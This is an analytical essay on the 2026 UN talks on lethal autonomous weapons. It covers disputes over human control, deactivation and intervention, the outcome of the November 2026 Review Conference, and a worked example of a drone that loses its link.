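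In the refugee example, the commander's honest determination before release would arguably satisfy the chair's sentence, regardless of the tractors that arrived later.

### A capacity to act "throughout the operation"

Ireland tried to close this gap. Its proposal accepted the new word order and stated that the text did not imply constant direct human control. But it would have required people to keep the "capacity to give effect" to their legal judgment "throughout the operation of the system". The Irish delegate argued that a decision made once, before activation, means less the longer a weapon operates. The delegate also claimed that states already meet the proposed standard in practice.

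Singapore doubted that a person could understand the situation and intervene meaningfully when incoming threats may reach an air-defence system within seconds. Its delegate also argued that a duty to give effect to human judgment throughout an operation seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of an autonomous weapon.

The first objection holds for a single interception. A missile that appears 6 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 20 seconds. In the warehouse example, noticing the change, understanding it and getting a decision took 32 seconds. A crew with those delays could not save a friendly aircraft that the system had mistaken for such a missile, though the crew might switch the system off before it fired at a second aircraft.

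Norway's reply to Singapore suggests that this would be enough. The Norwegian delegate explained that if the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the system at that point. On this reading, people don't need a veto over each shot if the law allows them to make the relevant judgment before switching the system on. Norway also wanted the text to mention reassessment when circumstances change, and based this on the duty of constant care in Article 57.

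Finland and Germany still thought the last words, "throughout the operation of the system", went too far, and would have deleted them. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. Deleting the words would have answered Finland's objection, but it would also have let a government argue that having the capacity at launch was enough. A phrase such as "for as long as intervention can still prevent the attack" would have allowed for the point of no return without ending the duty at launch.

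Finland raised a better alternative, noting that onboard software can abort an attack at any point in the authorised operation. Jensen similarly argues that a machine may do the cancelling. Using onboard software answers Singapore's concern about speed, provided the software can recognise the reason to stop. An interceptor might recognise a friendly radio signal, but it would be much harder for a drone to recognise a surrendering soldier.

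Israel resisted any wording that implied continuous supervision. Its delegate said that people can exercise judgment when they design a system, set its parameters, plan a mission and activate it. The delegate also opposed requiring a person to determine the legality of each use, and wanted the text to focus on whether the result complied with IHL. Under this approach, good advance limits in the warehouse attack would count as equal to an operator with an abort button if both prevented unlawful harm.

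Türkiye argued that human control over the use of force is not an established rule of customary law, though it supported such control as policy. It wanted the text to repeat that constant direct control was unnecessary, which Ireland's proposal already said. It also said that weapons must keep enough autonomy to defend themselves and complete their missions when an enemy disrupts their communications. This was the main difficulty, because a crew that cannot reach its weapon cannot put a new judgment into effect unless it has prepared the weapon for that situation.

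The ICRC agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which they can do by anticipating, directing and limiting them. A commander can limit the effects of a drone without steering it, for example by sending it over an empty training ground for five minutes.

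The ICRC did not accept that the accompanying measures were optional. It argued that they set no maximum area or duration, and that several required only that a user be able to do something, such as deactivate a weapon, without always having to do it. The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because their status is less likely to change before the weapon strikes.

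Other governments wanted stronger terms. Sri Lanka opposed the word "indirectly" because it could permit attacks without active supervision in real time, though it acknowledged the practical difficulties. Cuba proposed an explicit human capacity to intervene, correct or deactivate the system. Austria would not accept wording that suggested a single prior authorisation was enough, and Switzerland wanted the text to make clear that an assessment must have a practical effect on how the weapon operates. Egypt said it would rather acknowledge that more work was needed than agree on a text without substance.

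Pakistan made the strongest argument for this side by distinguishing care, which is how a person behaves, from capacity, which is what that person is able to do. A commander may plan an attack with great care and then have no way to respond when a bus arrives. If the rules require only care, that commander has complied with them, regardless of what the weapon can do.

The opponents are right that a single duty cannot suit both a 20-second interception and an hour-long search. That is a reason to make the duty stricter for weapons that operate longer rather than drop it for all of them. Civilians are much more likely to enter an area during an hour than during 20 seconds, and people have more time to learn of their arrival. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked in 2025 whether compliance always needs direct control during target selection and attack.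 By September 2026 even Ireland accepted that it does not, so states could have focused on which weapons need a link and for how long.

### What the group adopted

On the evening of 4 September, with the report unfinished, the chair suspended the meeting and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for meeting a deadline that has effectively passed. Delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed.

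The chair later summarised the report for the officials preparing the CCW's review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and measures for exercising that control and judgment. The agreed text therefore includes both human judgment and the disputed word order.

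It is less clear what happened to the deactivation clause. Human Rights Watch does not include it in its list of what the final text lost, which suggests that some version survived. The chair's summary mentions measures of control without listing them. Neither account shows whether states still have to ensure "timely" deactivation or whether the United States obtained its weaker wording about feasibility and military purpose. The two versions differ enough that anyone citing the report as support for a duty to keep an abort button would need to check the exact wording first.

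Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of that day. Other states are free to disagree, but the statement will make it harder to argue later that everyone had accepted a new duty of supervision.

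Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened provisions that had wide support. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch also says the text covers only IHL rather than all international law. The chair's phrase, "law applicable in armed conflict", seems somewhat broader, and Norway had argued during the talks that such wording could include human rights law where it applies.

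The loss of design and development matters most for stopping an attack. After launch, a commander cannot add a radio receiver to a drone or program its response to a lost link. States could still consider these features under a rule on use, because a commander who needs an abort function must choose a weapon that has one. But the commander can choose only from the weapons the armed force has bought.

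Predictability also affects intervention, because an operator must know what a weapon is about to do to judge whether it needs stopping. The United Nations transcript of a later session shows that states disagreed partly about how much predictability to require. Singapore, Australia and France wanted to require "adequate" or "sufficient" predictability, since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Ukraine wanted to keep the requirement and argued that any responsible user would want a predictable weapon. The chair says the final report requires instead that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This could achieve much of what a predictability requirement would if armed forces test their weapons under jamming, as the Pentagon's directive implies they should.

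The report also covers fewer weapons than many readers might expect. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, quotes the report's description of a system that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator. However, the word "capable" makes the description broad, and Sari warns that it might include parts of a sensor network merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack.

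However, the text excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen the specific target or group of targets. During the talks, Brazil objected that a weapon should not be exempt just because someone had chosen its target, if the circumstances of the attack were still unknown. Israel replied that a person had already made the critical judgment by choosing the target. The dispute over Ireland's proposal was much the same. A person may correctly choose a barracks as the target without knowing that it will be a school by the time the weapon arrives.

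AI decision-support systems generally fall outside the UN text because people approve the targets they recommend. If the accounts of officials and officers are accurate, the strikes in Minab and most of those in Gaza would also fall outside it. The ordinary law of war applies to them, but the UN text adds little.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that the majority supports.

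On 21 November 2026, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing IHL already covers these weapons. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, had led the push for a binding protocol.

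The conference instead gave the GGE two more years to work out "an international instrument". The experts will draft provisions in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether to adopt them as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

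Both reactions are understandable. The GGE's previous mandate was to formulate "elements", and it can now draft an instrument. But states have postponed deciding whether the instrument will be binding, and that will remain unsettled during the next two years of drafting. Some governments may accept stronger wording on intervention if they expect a voluntary framework, while others may hold out for weaker wording in case the result becomes binding.

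The group also has to decide what the agreed words mean for an operator. "Control and human judgment" could require a working link for any weapon that stays active for an hour, or only that a commander take care before launch.

### A drone that loses its link after launch

Suppose a crew sends a drone to attack a rocket launcher in an orchard, ten minutes' flight away. In the second minute, jamming cuts the crew's link to the drone. In the fifth, a truck brings fruit pickers to the orchard, and in the sixth, a villager phones the crew to say so. The launcher is still there. The crew now know that an attack would kill civilians, and they conclude that the deaths would be excessive, but they cannot contact the drone to stop it.

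If the operator selected this launcher before the link failed, the drone is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. It may continue towards the launcher as long as it keeps to the commander's time, area and other constraints. It must not choose a different target if the launcher has driven away. If it can no longer keep to the constraints, it must end the attack, because without a link it cannot ask the operator for input. The arrival of the pickers breaks a constraint only if the commander set one about civilians. The directive does not specify whether ending the attack means returning, circling or self-destructing.

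The UN text would probably not apply to this drone, because a person chose the specific target. The crew would still have a duty under Article 57 to cancel the attack, but they would have no way to do so.

Suppose the operator had instead set the drone to search one square kilometre for any rocket launcher for up to 15 minutes. Under the directive, the drone is an autonomous weapon, so officials would have had to approve it before development and again before fielding, unless they had waived the review. They should have seen test results for its behaviour under jamming. The rule on time and area would still allow the drone to strike the launcher among the fruit pickers.

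The UN text does cover this second drone. Someone would have had to judge beforehand that the attack would comply with IHL, and during a harvest that judgment should have included the chance of people coming to an orchard. What the text would require after the link failed depends on the disputed wording:

- Under the December 2025 draft, a timer that switched the drone off after 15 minutes would be enough. The drone reaches the orchard after ten.
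- Under the American wording on deactivation, the drone could continue, because destroying the launcher still serves a military purpose. The American measure on cancelling attacks would apply only if cancelling was feasible, and the crew have no link.
- Under Ireland's wording, the crew would need to retain the capacity to act on what the villager told them. An armed force could meet this standard by giving the drone a link that survives jamming or by programming it to break off when it loses contact.

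Ireland's wording would protect the fruit pickers best, but if the drone broke off its attack whenever it lost contact, a jammer could also protect the launcher. A force could limit that risk by deciding before launch how the drone should respond to a lost link in each place. The directive does not prevent an American commander from doing this, and the commander could make a working link one of the constraints the drone must meet before it attacks.
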